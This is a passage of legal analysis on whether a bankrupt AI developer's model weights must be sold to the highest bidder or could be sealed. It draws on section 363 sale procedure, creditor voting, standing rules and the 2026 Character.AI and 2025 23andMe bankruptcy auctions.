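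Managers in Chapter 11 have more room to avoid a sale, at least for a while. Only the debtor can file a plan at the start of the case, and no rule requires it to seek a sale. Lubben quotes an account of Eastern Airlines, whose chief executive put off an obviously necessary sale for years. Its assets eventually sold for a fraction of their initial value. A developer's managers could stall in the same way, and a model loses commercial value as competitors release better ones. After two years, creditors might have little left to gain from selling it. But somebody would have to fund the company for those two years, and *Eastern* is one of the episodes that led lenders to demand more control.

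Impatient creditors could ask the court to appoint a trustee. If it did, the old managers could try to regain control under the U.S. Code's *Termination of trustee's appointment*, which lets the court restore them at any time before it confirms a plan. They would probably fail if their only complaint was that the trustee wanted to sell. In a 1981 case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Utah refused to overrule a trustee's business decision or to put the debtor back in charge because of that decision.

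### Creditors who would accept less

Creditors can choose to give up their own money, though a fiduciary cannot make that choice for them. If enough of them would rather have a model sealed than receive their share of its sale price, the duty to maximize value need not prevent this. This is a serious objection to the second premise, which assumes that creditors want as much cash as possible.

The bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, shows that creditors can want something other than the highest price. Purdue filed for Chapter 11 in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits over addiction and overdose deaths. Its main creditors included states, cities, counties and Native American tribes, as well as individual victims. Instead of auctioning the business, they negotiated a plan to transfer it to a new company with a public purpose, which would help pay for treating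 and preventing addiction. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected an early version of the plan. As Hampson notes, the Court held that the Code does not let a plan release claims against people who are not bankrupt, here the Sackler family who owned Purdue, without the claimholders' consent. The ruling did not rule out a public-purpose successor, and in November 2025 a New York bankruptcy judge approved a revised plan that kept it, with the handover due in 2026.

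Purdue is a better precedent for restricting a dangerous business than for ending one. Its successor was to keep selling opioids, with limits on how it marketed them. The drugs have legitimate medical uses, and revenue from selling them would fund part of the creditors' recovery. Governments that were spending heavily on the opioid crisis still chose to supervise the business rather than close it. They might likewise prefer to place an AI model under a public owner or a restricted license rather than freeze it.

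Creditors who wanted a freeze would need a Chapter 11 plan. In Chapter 7, they can elect the trustee and an advisory committee, but they do not vote on what happens to the assets. In Chapter 11, a class of creditors accepts a plan if those voting for it hold at least two-thirds of the amount voted and are more than half of the voters. Even if a class accepts the plan, section 1129(a)(7) requires that every creditor who votes against it receive at least as much as in a Chapter 7 liquidation, where a trustee would have sold the model. Secured lenders must get the value of their collateral unless they agree to less, and the plan must also pay the costs of the case.

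Whether the estate can afford this depends mostly on how much the developer has borrowed. In the earlier example, the developer has a model worth $400 million, other assets worth $100 million, costs of $50 million and $1.5 billion owed to ordinary unsecured creditors. If it also owed $20 billion to governments and victims after an AI disaster, and had no secured lender, a full sale would leave $450 million for $21.5 billion of claims, or about two cents on the dollar. If the governments and victims voted to seal the model and everyone else voted against, the plan would have to cover $50 million of costs and pay the dissenters about $31 million. The $100 million of other assets would be enough. The governments and victims would give up $400 million, which is only about two cents for each dollar they are owed.

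The same plan fails if a lender is owed $300 million and has a lien on everything. The estate would need $350 million for the lender and the costs of the case, plus about $10 million for the dissenting creditors, but would have only $100 million from its other assets. Even if the governments and victims gave up everything they stood to receive, the plan would be about $260 million short. The model would have to be sold unless a government or foundation filled the gap or the lender agreed to take a loss.

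Purdue was close to the first example. It had no significant debt to banks or bondholders, so no lienholder was waiting for a sale. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it had raised money mainly by selling shares and failed because of the harm its model did. Governments would then hold large claims and might reasonably care more about preventing a second disaster than about recovering two cents on the dollar. Individual victims might disagree, since someone with medical bills may need even a small payment. Each victim who votes against the plan adds to its cost.

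Most businesses fail because they run out of money. An AI developer that failed this way would have very different creditors, mainly the cloud companies that rent out computing, but also lenders, chip suppliers and landlords. If the estate rejected a long-term computing contract, the cloud company would have a claim for damages and could become the largest unsecured creditor. It would have little reason to vote for a freeze, because a buyer that kept the model running might rent the same data centers. Some cloud companies also develop AI and might want to bid for the weights themselves.

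Customers and employees would also be creditors, and some of them might favor a freeze on principle. Hampson suggests that creditors who want to hold a benefit corporation to its mission could ask the court to appoint a "benefit committee" to argue for that mission. The idea is new. Such a committee would give these creditors a lawyer and a place in the negotiations, but not a veto over creditors who want to be paid.

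## How a section 363 sale chooses the buyer

A trustee or board that decides to sell the weights must find a buyer and get a judge's permission. Section 363(b), reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, allows a sale outside the ordinary course of business only "after notice and a hearing". A developer in Chapter 11 can keep selling subscriptions without asking the court, but not its model. 23andMe sold its assets through this procedure in 2025. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 and has since auctioned its platform under the same section.

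A sale can also result in a freeze, since a charity or a government could buy the weights to seal them and the estate would still get money for its property. The third premise, that a sale pays creditors more than a freeze, then depends on whether buyers who would use the weights outbid those who would seal them. The fourth, that courts approve such sales, depends on which buyers a judge will accept.

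### From marketing to closing

Many section 363 sales take place within the first 60 to 90 days of a case, according to *Auction Theory*, a guide by lawyers and bankers who run these sales (Peterman, Carey and colleagues, 2025). The seller usually hires an investment banker to look for buyers. The banker may contact hundreds of companies or only one, and later testifies that the search was thorough. Interested buyers sign confidentiality agreements before they can read the company's documents. A banker selling a frontier model would call other AI developers and cloud companies, and would have little reason to call a charity that wanted to seal it.

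Often the seller signs a contract with one bidder, the *stalking horse*, before filing for bankruptcy. This bidder's price becomes the minimum for the auction, and its contract becomes the template for other bids. In return, it asks for a *break-up fee*, typically 3 to 5 percent of its price, which the estate pays if someone else wins. It usually asks for its expenses as well. A competing bidder has to exceed the stalking horse's price by enough to cover both, plus an agreed increment.

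The seller then asks the court to approve the bidding procedures, which set the deadline, the deposit (sometimes as much as 10 percent of the price) and the proof of funds that each bidder must provide. Competing bids generally have to follow the stalking horse's terms closely. Peterman and colleagues note that judges examine the procedures carefully because the procedures can influence who wins. A charity still collecting pledges might have only a few weeks to show that it had the money.

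If nobody else qualifies, the seller cancels the auction and the stalking horse wins. Otherwise the bidding may last one or more days, and the seller chooses the "highest or otherwise best" bid after consulting the secured lenders and the creditors' committee. A late bid succeeded at 23andMe but failed at Instant Brands, a kitchenware company that sold most of its assets in 2023. A losing bidder offered $136 million the day after a rival had won with $122.6 million, but the Texas judge refused to reopen the auction, to protect the integrity of the process.

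The hearing usually follows within days. The judge hears objections and considers whether the buyer acted in good faith and whether the seller had a sound business reason for the sale. The judge looks more closely at a sale to an insider, such as a founder buying back the company's model. The order approving the sale takes effect after 14 days unless the judge waives the delay, and the parties can then close. The buyer normally takes the assets as they are, with few promises from the seller.

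### The business reason

The usual test for approving a sale comes from *Committee of Equity Security Holders v. Lionel Corporation* (Cardamone, 1983), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Lionel, a toy train maker in Chapter 11, wanted to sell its most valuable asset, an 82 percent stake in the profitable electronics company Dale, for $50 million. Its chief executive testified that the only reason for selling before a reorganization plan was that the creditors' committee insisted on it, and the evidence showed that the stake was not losing value. Lionel's shareholders objected that an early sale would deprive them of the disclosure and vote that come with a plan.

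The court reversed the sale by two votes to one. Cardamone held that a judge must find a good business reason in the evidence, and that pleasing major creditors is not enough. The judge should consider how much of the estate the asset represents, how the price compares with any appraisal, and how soon a plan is likely. Perhaps the most important factor is whether the asset is gaining or losing value.

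A frontier model would probably pass this test more easily than Dale. Cardamone reviewed older cases that allowed early sales of "perishable" property. In a 1913 case, the court ruled that handkerchiefs qualified because their price would drop after Christmas. In a 1964 case, a hotel chain wanted to buy an unfinished building near the New York World's Fair, and the offer was unlikely to be repeated once the fair opened. Model weights are perishable in the same sense, because they lose value as competitors release better models.

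Opponents of a quick sale can cite *Lionel*, which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York has read to mean that a company cannot routinely sell everything at the start of a Chapter 11 case if someone objects. But an objector who wins on this ground gets only a delay, because the company can still sell the weights later through a plan. Judge Winter, dissenting in *Lionel*, predicted that the Dale stake would be sold anyway once the shareholders had used their veto to negotiate a better deal for themselves. In Chapter 7 there is no plan to protect, and the trustee's statutory job is to sell.

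The test also does not cover how the buyer's use of the asset would affect other people. Cardamone told judges to serve the interests of the debtor, its creditors and its shareholders. The list of factors is not exclusive, so a judge could admit evidence that a model is dangerous, but nothing in *Lionel* would require the judge to give it any weight.

### Liens and bids without cash

Buyers pay more for property that comes without the seller's debts. Section 363(f) allows a sale *free and clear* of other parties' interests if any one of five conditions applies. The two most useful for a sale of weights are the lienholder's consent and a price greater than "the aggregate value of all liens". Courts disagree about whether that value is the full debt or only what the collateral is worth. Another condition applies if the holder of an interest could be legally compelled to accept money instead,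 but Peterman and colleagues cite a 2014 New York ruling that read it narrowly. A low bidder who wants clean title therefore usually needs the lender's agreement.

The sale order can also protect the buyer from claims over what the bankrupt company did. People whom a model had already injured would normally have to collect from the estate, and the new owner could run the same model without owing them anything for those injuries. But Peterman and colleagues list intellectual property infringement and some product liability claims among those that may survive a sale.

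Under section 363(k), a secured lender can bid the debt it is owed, dollar for dollar, instead of cash, unless the court finds cause to forbid this. The lender can bid the whole debt even when the collateral is worth less, according to a legislative note on GovInfo. Such a *credit bid* can discourage other bidders, because a lender with a large unpaid loan can keep raising its offer without spending cash.

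Investors sometimes buy a loan from the original lender to use this right, a strategy known as "loan to own". A foundation that wanted to seal a model could do the same, but it would save money only if the lender sold the loan at a discount. A lender that expects a high bid for the model has no reason to discount the loan.

### A hypothetical auction

Suppose an estate's only valuable asset is its model. The estate owes $400 million to a lender with a lien on all its assets, $30 million in case costs and $1 billion to unsecured creditors. A rival developer bids $600 million and would use the model. A charity bids $150 million and would seal the weights. There are no break-up fees.

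| | Rival's bid | Charity's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $600 million | $150 million |
| Paid to the lender | $400 million | $150 million |
| Paid toward case costs | $30 million | $0 |
| Left for unsecured creditors | $170 million | $0 |
| Unsecured creditors' recovery | 17 cents on the dollar | nothing |

The charity's $150 million bid does not cover the lien, so it would leave the lender $250 million short and the estate's lawyers unpaid. If the rival dropped out, the lender could still beat the charity with a credit bid and then sell or license the model. The lender would accept the $150 million only if it doubted that the weights would ever bring in more.

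The charity could win in two ways. It could match the rival's $600 million, and the creditors would then have no financial reason to object to a freeze because they would receive the same amount from either buyer. Or it could bid $430 million, enough to pay the lender and the case costs in full, if the unsecured creditors agreed to forgo the $170 million they would receive from the rival's bid. Even the lower bid is $280 million more than the charity has offered.

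It also requires every unsecured creditor to agree, because a section 363 sale has no vote that could bind a minority. If creditors with 80 percent of the claims gave up their shares, the charity would still have to pay the others their 17 cents on the dollar. That would add $34 million and bring the price to $464 million. If the rival were also the stalking horse, with a 3 percent break-up fee, each of these totals would rise by $18 million.

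If rival developers' offers fell by 5 percent a month, the $600 million bid would be worth about $441 million after six months. Unsecured creditors would then share $11 million, or about one cent on the dollar, even if the case costs had not grown. After another month they would get nothing. They would therefore push hard for a quick sale, and a judge applying *Lionel* would have a good reason to approve it. After a delay, unsecured creditors would give up much less money by supporting a freeze, but the charity would still have to find close to $430 million.

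Persuading rival developers not to bid, so that a charity could buy the model for less and seal it, would be risky under section 363(n). If an agreement among potential bidders controlled the sale price, the trustee can cancel the sale or recover the difference between the price and the property's value. The court can also award punitive damages against bidders who willfully disregarded the rule. The developers might have good motives, but their agreement would work by holding down the price. Each developer could still decide on its own not to bid.

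The third premise is therefore a prediction that buyers who want to run a model will outbid those who want to lock it away. Governments and the largest foundations could afford $600 million, and no rule in section 363 would stop them from buying a model and locking it away.

### When creditors tried to give up their share

The bankruptcy of Alex Jones, who runs the conspiracy site Infowars, tested the second route on a much smaller scale. Jones had claimed that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School never happened. Relatives of the victims won about $1.3 billion in damages, and Jones filed for bankruptcy. The Public's Radio's *Judge denies Sandy Hook families deal for a new auction* reports that the larger group of families, who had sued in Connecticut, cared more about shutting down Infowars than about the money. A smaller group, who had sued in Texas, was more inclined to take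 its compensation.

In November 2024, the trustee auctioned the assets of Infowars. A company linked to Jones offered $3.5 million in cash and planned to let Jones stay on the air. The satirical news site The Onion offered half as much cash and planned to turn Infowars into a parody of itself. The Connecticut families supported The Onion's bid by promising to give up $750,000 of their own proceeds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The trustee valued the combined offer at $7 million, according to NBC Chicago, and chose it.

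Above the Law's *The Onion Gets Peeled* (2024) explains that the promise was meant to leave the Texas families better off than the higher cash bid would. A settlement the families later proposed would have given the Texas group a quarter of the proceeds. With that split, and ignoring costs, the Texas families would have received $875,000 from the $3.5 million bid but only $437,500 from The Onion's cash. The Connecticut families could have more than covered the difference with $750,000 of their own money.

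Judge Christopher Lopez refused to approve the sale of Infowars to The Onion. He found no fraud or collusion but criticized the offer's complexity. WBHM's *Bankruptcy judge rejects The Onion’s bid for Infowars* reports that he also faulted the lack of transparency and the failure to maximize value for creditors. The auction rules had not allowed bids with contingencies. In early 2025 he also rejected the Sandy Hook families' settlement, mainly because the company that owned the assets was no longer in bankruptcy, and said that in any future sale "cash will be king". A state-court receiver later tried to take over Infowars and lease its intellectual property to The Onion, but lower courts blocked this. Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal* reports that the Texas Supreme Court left their orders in place.

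This was one bankruptcy judge's decision and does not bind other judges. Creditors who wanted to freeze a model could avoid some of the same problems by asking the court to allow waivers in the bidding procedures. They could also state the exact amount they were giving up and show that every other creditor would receive at least as much cash as from the rival's bid. They would have to keep the arrangement simple, because courts reject sales that amount to disguised reorganization plans. In *Braniff Airways* (1983), the Fifth Circuit refused to approve a sale whose terms required secured creditors to vote for a future plan.

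Gupta, Shanks and colleagues (2025) ask whether "maximizing value" can include more than money. Their bankruptcy conference materials, *Rethinking the Asset Sale*, list the question for discussion but do not answer it.

### Who may object

Section 1109(b) gives any "party in interest" in a Chapter 11 case the right to be heard on any issue. It lists the debtor, creditors, shareholders, their committees and certain trustees, but others can qualify. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) read the section broadly in *Truck Insurance Exchange v. Kaiser Gypsum*. Truck insured two companies that had sold asbestos products and would have to pay up to $500,000 for each of thousands of injury claims. Lower courts had refused to hear its objections to the companies' reorganization plan because the plan did not increase its obligations under the policies. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that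 Truck could be heard because the proceedings might directly and adversely affect it, whether or not its objections had merit.

A group that campaigns against dangerous AI could find support in parts of the opinion. The Court defined parties in interest as those "potentially concerned with or affected by" a proceeding, and praised broad participation. But it observed that everyone on the statutory list has a financial interest in the estate or represents someone who does. It left open whether "truly peripheral parties" have a direct enough interest, and stressed that a right to be heard does not give a party a vote or a veto.

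Lower courts are still working out the limits. Mealey's' *Shepard's Analysis Of U.S. Supreme Court Bankruptcy Standing Ruling* (2025) counted 52 federal decisions referring to *Truck* by December 2025. In one of them, the Delaware Bankruptcy Court (2025) concluded that judges must still adjust how far each party may participate, so that parties can protect their legitimate interests but not misuse their procedural rights to gain an advantage in other disputes.

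The closest precedent for a safety group is discouraging, though it predates *Truck*. Georgia Bankruptcy Blog's *Do Activists Have Standing to Object to a Chapter 11 Plan* describes readers and community activists who opposed a newspaper publisher's bankruptcy plan. The court refused to hear them because the plan didn't affect any of their legally protected interests. People who fear what a model might do under a new owner have more at stake than newspaper readers, but they share that risk with the rest of the public, so most judges would probably call their interest indirect.

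Outsiders are in no better position in Chapter 7, where section 1109 does not apply and courts generally look for a direct financial interest. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Maidan, In re* (2023) summarizes a New York case in which an objector could not oppose a trustee's sale because it was not a creditor and had no direct economic interest in the property.

A safety group could get around this by becoming a creditor. Suppliers often sell their claims against a bankrupt company, and buying even a small unpaid invoice would put the group on Chapter 11's list of parties entitled to be heard, though the judge could still limit how much it said. Federal Rule of Bankruptcy Procedure 2018 also gives the judge discretion to let an interested outsider intervene for cause. Bidding in the auction may not give the group standing to object to the sale. Debtwire reports that the judge in the Rite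 Aid case agreed that a disappointed bidder had no such standing.

Governments are in a stronger position. A developer will often owe taxes, which makes the tax authority a creditor, and the US Trustee may speak on any issue even without a claim. Congress has also given the Securities and Exchange Commission an express right to raise any issue in a public company's Chapter 11 case, according to the Senate report in Casemine's *11 U.S.C. § 1109*. The SEC used this right in *Lionel*, where it had no money at stake, and the appeals court ruled for the side it had supported. No AI safety agency has a comparable right, although a judge would be unlikely to turn away a government lawyer with evidence of a serious danger. It would be harder to give the judge a legal reason to reject the highest bid.

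### After the sale closes

Appealing is harder than objecting, because courts have traditionally required an appellant to be a "person aggrieved" by the order. When a judge approved the section 363 sale of the carmaker Chrysler in 2009, the consumer groups Public Citizen and the Center for Auto Safety were among those who filed notices of appeal. Credit Slips' *Chrysler Sale Order Appeals* (2009) questions whether either group qualified, but finds no such problem for an individual who had an injury claim and sat on the creditors' committee.

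A successful appeal may come too late to undo the sale. Under section 363(m), a reversal does not undo a sale to a good-faith buyer, even one who knew about the appeal, unless a court had paused the sale by granting a stay. Opponents therefore have 14 days to obtain one, or less if the bankruptcy judge has waived the waiting period, and they may have to post a bond against the cost of delay. Section 363(m) does not protect a bad-faith buyer, but any buyer can copy the weights within hours of receiving them, and a later order to return the file would not guarantee that every copy was gone.

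## The Character.AI sale of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Character.AI put its models up for auction under section 363. The company runs a platform where users create chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had pushed teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that it settled several of these lawsuits earlier in 2026.

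The company, legally named Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12. It owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month. Management stayed in charge as debtor in possession and ran the sale itself, without a trustee.

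Knapp (2026), in *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*, quotes the company's plan for a "value-maximizing sale", which is almost the same wording as the argument's second premise. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a bidder who would keep the platform running, and that it would wind the platform down if no such bidder appeared.

The estate could still have sold the weights without the app, so winding down the platform would not have frozen the models. Disney also planned to license some of the technology whether or not the platform survived.

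### Disney's head start

In September 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over chatbots that used Disney characters without permission. Rijo (2026), in *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*, reports that the two companies signed a term sheet on September 18, 2026, along with an agreement that let Disney recruit certain employees. Disney hired 66 of the 86 staff and budgeted $180 million for them. It also hired the chief executive, Karandeep Anand.

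Disney offered much less, $20 million, for a perpetual, non-exclusive license to certain intellectual property and for some of the company's legal claims. It did not want the app or the users' chats. Because the license was non-exclusive, the estate could accept Disney's offer and still sell the models to someone else. That helped creditors but would have made a freeze harder, because anyone who bought the models to seal them would also have had to outbid Disney, or Disney would have kept its rights to the licensed technology.

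The company made Disney the stalking horse for the license, with a $700,000 break-up fee, and required rivals to bid at least $21.7 million. State attorneys general objected that any bid above about $15.2 million would leave the estate better off. Disney had already paid $5.5 million, which the estate would keep whoever won, so its bid would bring in only $14.5 million more, and a rival needed to exceed only that amount plus the fee. On those figures, a $21 million bid would have been worth $5.8 million more to the estate than Disney's, but it was below the required minimum.

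### The states' conditions

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had entered the case on October 14, two days after the filing. They warned that any buyer of the app or its data would have to meet nine conditions. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes conditions that include effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. Another condition would forbid a buyer from training models on users' chats beyond what the users had agreed to, but it would not affect the models that the company had already trained.

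By the end of October, 40 states, the District of Columbia and the US Trustee had objected to the auction's proposed bidding rules. The states opposed the minimum bid and the *releases* that Character.AI had granted before the bankruptcy, in which it gave up legal claims against Disney and its own former chief executive. Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026) quotes a filing in which eight of the states called Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases".

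The states asked for a more competitive auction, which would probably have brought creditors more money. Their objection relied on the duty to maximize value and did not challenge it.

Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on October 30 that he would overrule the objections, and he entered the order setting the rules on November 4. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disney kept its fee and the $21.7 million minimum. The company revised the rules after the hearing, moving the auction from November 23 to December 1 and dropping a clause that would have treated a creditor's failure to object as consent to the sale. That clause could have harmed a creditor who missed the notice.

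A day after the order, the company filed a standard contract for prospective buyers of the rest of the business. As Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), the 48-page form left the price and the list of assets blank, offered everything "as is", and included none of the nine conditions. A state investigation would not count as a *material adverse effect*, the contract's standard for a serious problem with the business, so a buyer could not easily withdraw because of one.

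One would expect a seller with a duty to creditors to omit the conditions, because each would add to a buyer's costs or limit what it could do with the platform, and bidders would offer less. If the states wanted the conditions to bind a buyer through the sale, they would have to persuade the judge to include them in the order approving it.

### A buyer for the models

On November 14, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the stalking horse bidder for everything outside Disney's license. The bidder offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on certain liabilities, and would receive $350,000 if outbid. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) describes the court filing, which listed all of the company's AI models and weights among the assets, along with the app, the brand, nine patents and the users' accounts and chats. The company treated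 its weights as ordinary property for sale, as the first premise predicts.

Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day, so the states had no record to examine. This was not suspicious in itself, because investors often set up a new company to make a single purchase. The filing did not name the company's owner. In late November, Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

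The signed contract, filed on November 16, gave the buyer considerable protection. According to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), Character.AI made statements about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these would lapse when the sale closed. Smirks and Pangs made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after closing. The contract also called for a court order that would transfer the chats without further user consent and protect the buyer from claims over past conversations. The order could not impose obligations the buyer had not accepted.

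Terms like these put pressure on a judge. If Shannon added the states' conditions to the order, the buyer might be entitled to withdraw, and the company had already warned that it would close the platform if it had no workable bid.

### The request to leave models out

The states objected again on November 20, this time to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. The sale would cover the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The buyer would not have to honor users' deletion requests, and nothing would stop it from selling the chats again. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the states also argued that the company had promised users it would never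 sell their data. The company maintained that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

The states also asked Shannon to exclude certain categories of sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on them. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The Consumer Federation of America also raised model deletion in a letter to the judge (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

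This seems to be the closest anyone in the case came to asking for a freeze. According to Character.AI's documentation, it trains its models on users' conversations, so a broad exclusion could have removed most of the models from the sale and left the buyer with an app and little or nothing to run it. The buyer could have used an open-weight model or licensed one from another developer, but it would presumably have paid less. The excluded weights would have stayed with the estate, and someone would still have had to decide whether to delete them, store them or look for another buyer.

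Jones argues that Shannon should pause the sale until someone establishes how the company built its models. Deleting a child's chats does not necessarily remove what a model has learned from them. The investigation might be feasible, because the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from. With those records, a court might be able to identify which models used improperly collected data.

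But Jones accepts that the assets could lose value in the meantime, and the company also needed money to keep operating. At $8 million to $9 million a month, a three-month pause would have cost $24 million to $27 million, about as much cash as the platform eventually brought in. The pause might have cost less because most of the staff had left, but the estate would still have needed someone to fund it.

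The states did get an independent review. Shannon had declined on October 30 to require a privacy ombudsman, an expert who advises the court on sales of personal data, though he encouraged the company to consider one. On November 18, the US Trustee filed a notice appointing Lucy Thomson to the role. Her review covers AI-related assets as well as user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). But the review is about consumer privacy, and a model can be dangerous without containing anyone's private information.

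### The auction result

The company announced the winners on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

| | Platform and AI models | Technology license |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | Smirks and Pangs: $10 million in cash, plus assumed liabilities | Disney: $20 million |
| Payment if outbid | $350,000 | $700,000 |
| Winner | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
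| Winning bid | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash | $20 million |

Competing bidders raised the cash offer for the platform to almost two and a half times the opening bid. Immersive Holdings LLC became the backup bidder, entitled to buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fell through. Nobody outbid Disney for the license. The high minimum bid may have kept rivals away, as the states had feared, or few buyers may have wanted the technology once Disney had hired most of the people who built it.

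The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or the associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. It denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would operate the platform, and that adult users' information would be transferred so that they could keep their characters and chat histories.

The exclusion of minors is probably incomplete. The states had warned in October that the company might have recorded many children as adults, and the buyer could still receive those accounts. The announcement also lists the AI models among the assets sold and mentions no exception for models trained on minors' conversations.

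Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reported on December 6 that both sales still needed Shannon's approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. The company expected to close the sales around December 31. Under the notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), opponents who had waited for the auction result could raise only a few issues, such as how the company had conducted the auction or changed a stalking horse's contract. They could not object to the choice of either winner, because both had been stalking horses.

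### Why the estate looked for an operator

A freeze would have cost creditors a large part of their recovery, which supports the third premise. If the company had closed the platform and sealed the models, the estate would have received another $14.5 million from Disney and little else. The sale to Smirks and Pangs adds $24.7 million in cash, for a total of $39.2 million, and the buyer will also take over some of the company's debts. The company owes somewhat more than $50 million, so the platform sale could be worth more than 40 cents on the dollar to creditors, before deducting the costs of the case.

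After the states applied pressure, the company named the buyer's backer on the judge's order, an ombudsman began work, and the minors' accounts were excluded from the sale. The company did not attribute that exclusion to the states, but it had not offered it in the original contract, and the states had been demanding protection for children since October.

These changes probably cost little. About a tenth of US accounts were registered to minors, and Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. A buyer would have lost little without those accounts, but excluding the models would have removed much of what it was paying for. The judge in *HHH Choices* likewise put a charity's mission first largely because doing so cost creditors little.

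Someone who wanted to shelve the technology could have tried to buy it. Beating the winning bid for the platform would have taken roughly $33 million in cash, including the $350,000 payment to Smirks and Pangs, and outbidding Disney would have taken at least $21.7 million more. A large foundation could have afforded the total of about $55 million, though Smirks and Pangs or Disney could have raised their offers. Some of the states might have welcomed a buyer that promised to delete the chats. Nobody is known to have made such an offer. The company's banker was looking for someone to run a chatbot business, and the people most worried about advanced AI had little reason to spend $55 million on this one.

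### The difference a frontier model would make

The objections to the Character.AI sale concerned harm to the platform's own users, especially children, and what a buyer might do with their conversations. Nobody argued that the models could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, or that they might escape human control, so Shannon did not have to consider whether a judge may reject the highest bid because a model could injure people who have never used it. The states could also cite consumer protection and privacy laws. An objector who feared a model's capabilities would need to find a different law or persuade the judge that section 363 itself allows a bid to be rejected for that reason.

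A frontier model would also attract different bidders. An investment fund could take over Character.AI's app for $24.7 million in cash, but a developer that had spent billions on training would expect offers from rival laboratories and cloud companies. With hundreds of millions of dollars or more at stake, creditors would resist a freeze harder than they resisted anything in this case. The federal government would also be more likely to intervene. Nearly all the pressure here came from the states, and the main federal participant was the US Trustee, who was concerned with privacy and the fairness of the auction.

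If the court refused to approve the sale to Smirks and Pangs, opponents of a frontier sale would have a more useful precedent than anything Shannon had decided by early December, because a judge would have put creditors' money at risk to protect people outside the bankruptcy. But the refusal would not freeze Character.AI's models. Immersive Holdings would be next in line to buy them, and if that sale failed too, the estate would still have the weights.

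## Laws outside bankruptcy that can block or condition a sale

The fifth premise is that no outside law stops the estate from selling the weights. In *23andMe Holding Co* (June 2025), Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled on privacy objections much like those that states later raised in the Character.AI case. His ruling is the most detailed recent discussion of whether a bankrupt company must obey state laws that restrict what it can sell.

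### The auction of 23andMe

23andMe tested customers' saliva and told them about their ancestry and health risks. It had about 13 million customers when it went bankrupt. In 2023, hackers obtained personal data on roughly 7 million of them, and the resulting legal claims were perhaps the biggest strain on its finances.

Seven bidders competed in a three-day auction in May 2025, with bidding opening at $52 million. The drugmaker Regeneron won with $256 million, and TTAM Research Institute came second with $146 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had created and funded TTAM, a nonprofit, to buy the company. TTAM then won the reopened bidding with a late offer of $305 million, because Regeneron did not raise its bid.

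TTAM had a public mission, like the charity that might want to seal a model, but it won by paying the most. The company's independent directors had chosen Regeneron when Regeneron's bid was $110 million higher. TTAM also planned to keep the business running with the same products and to offer every employee a job.

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mostly on privacy grounds. Many of them dropped their opposition before or during the hearing, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not. Statutes in all five require a genetic testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before it transfers their genetic data to someone else, and 23andMe did not intend to ask for that consent.

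### Whether the Bankruptcy Code overrides state law

Walsh began with the text of the Code, which addresses state restrictions on transfer in three places. Section 541(c) brings property into the estate despite any law that restricts its transfer, but does not address its later sale. Section 363(l) lets the estate sell property despite a law that would take it away because the owner is insolvent or bankrupt. Section 363(d) requires a nonprofit to follow the state laws that normally govern its transfers. None of these provisions covers a for-profit company that wants to sell something in breach of a law that applies to everyone.

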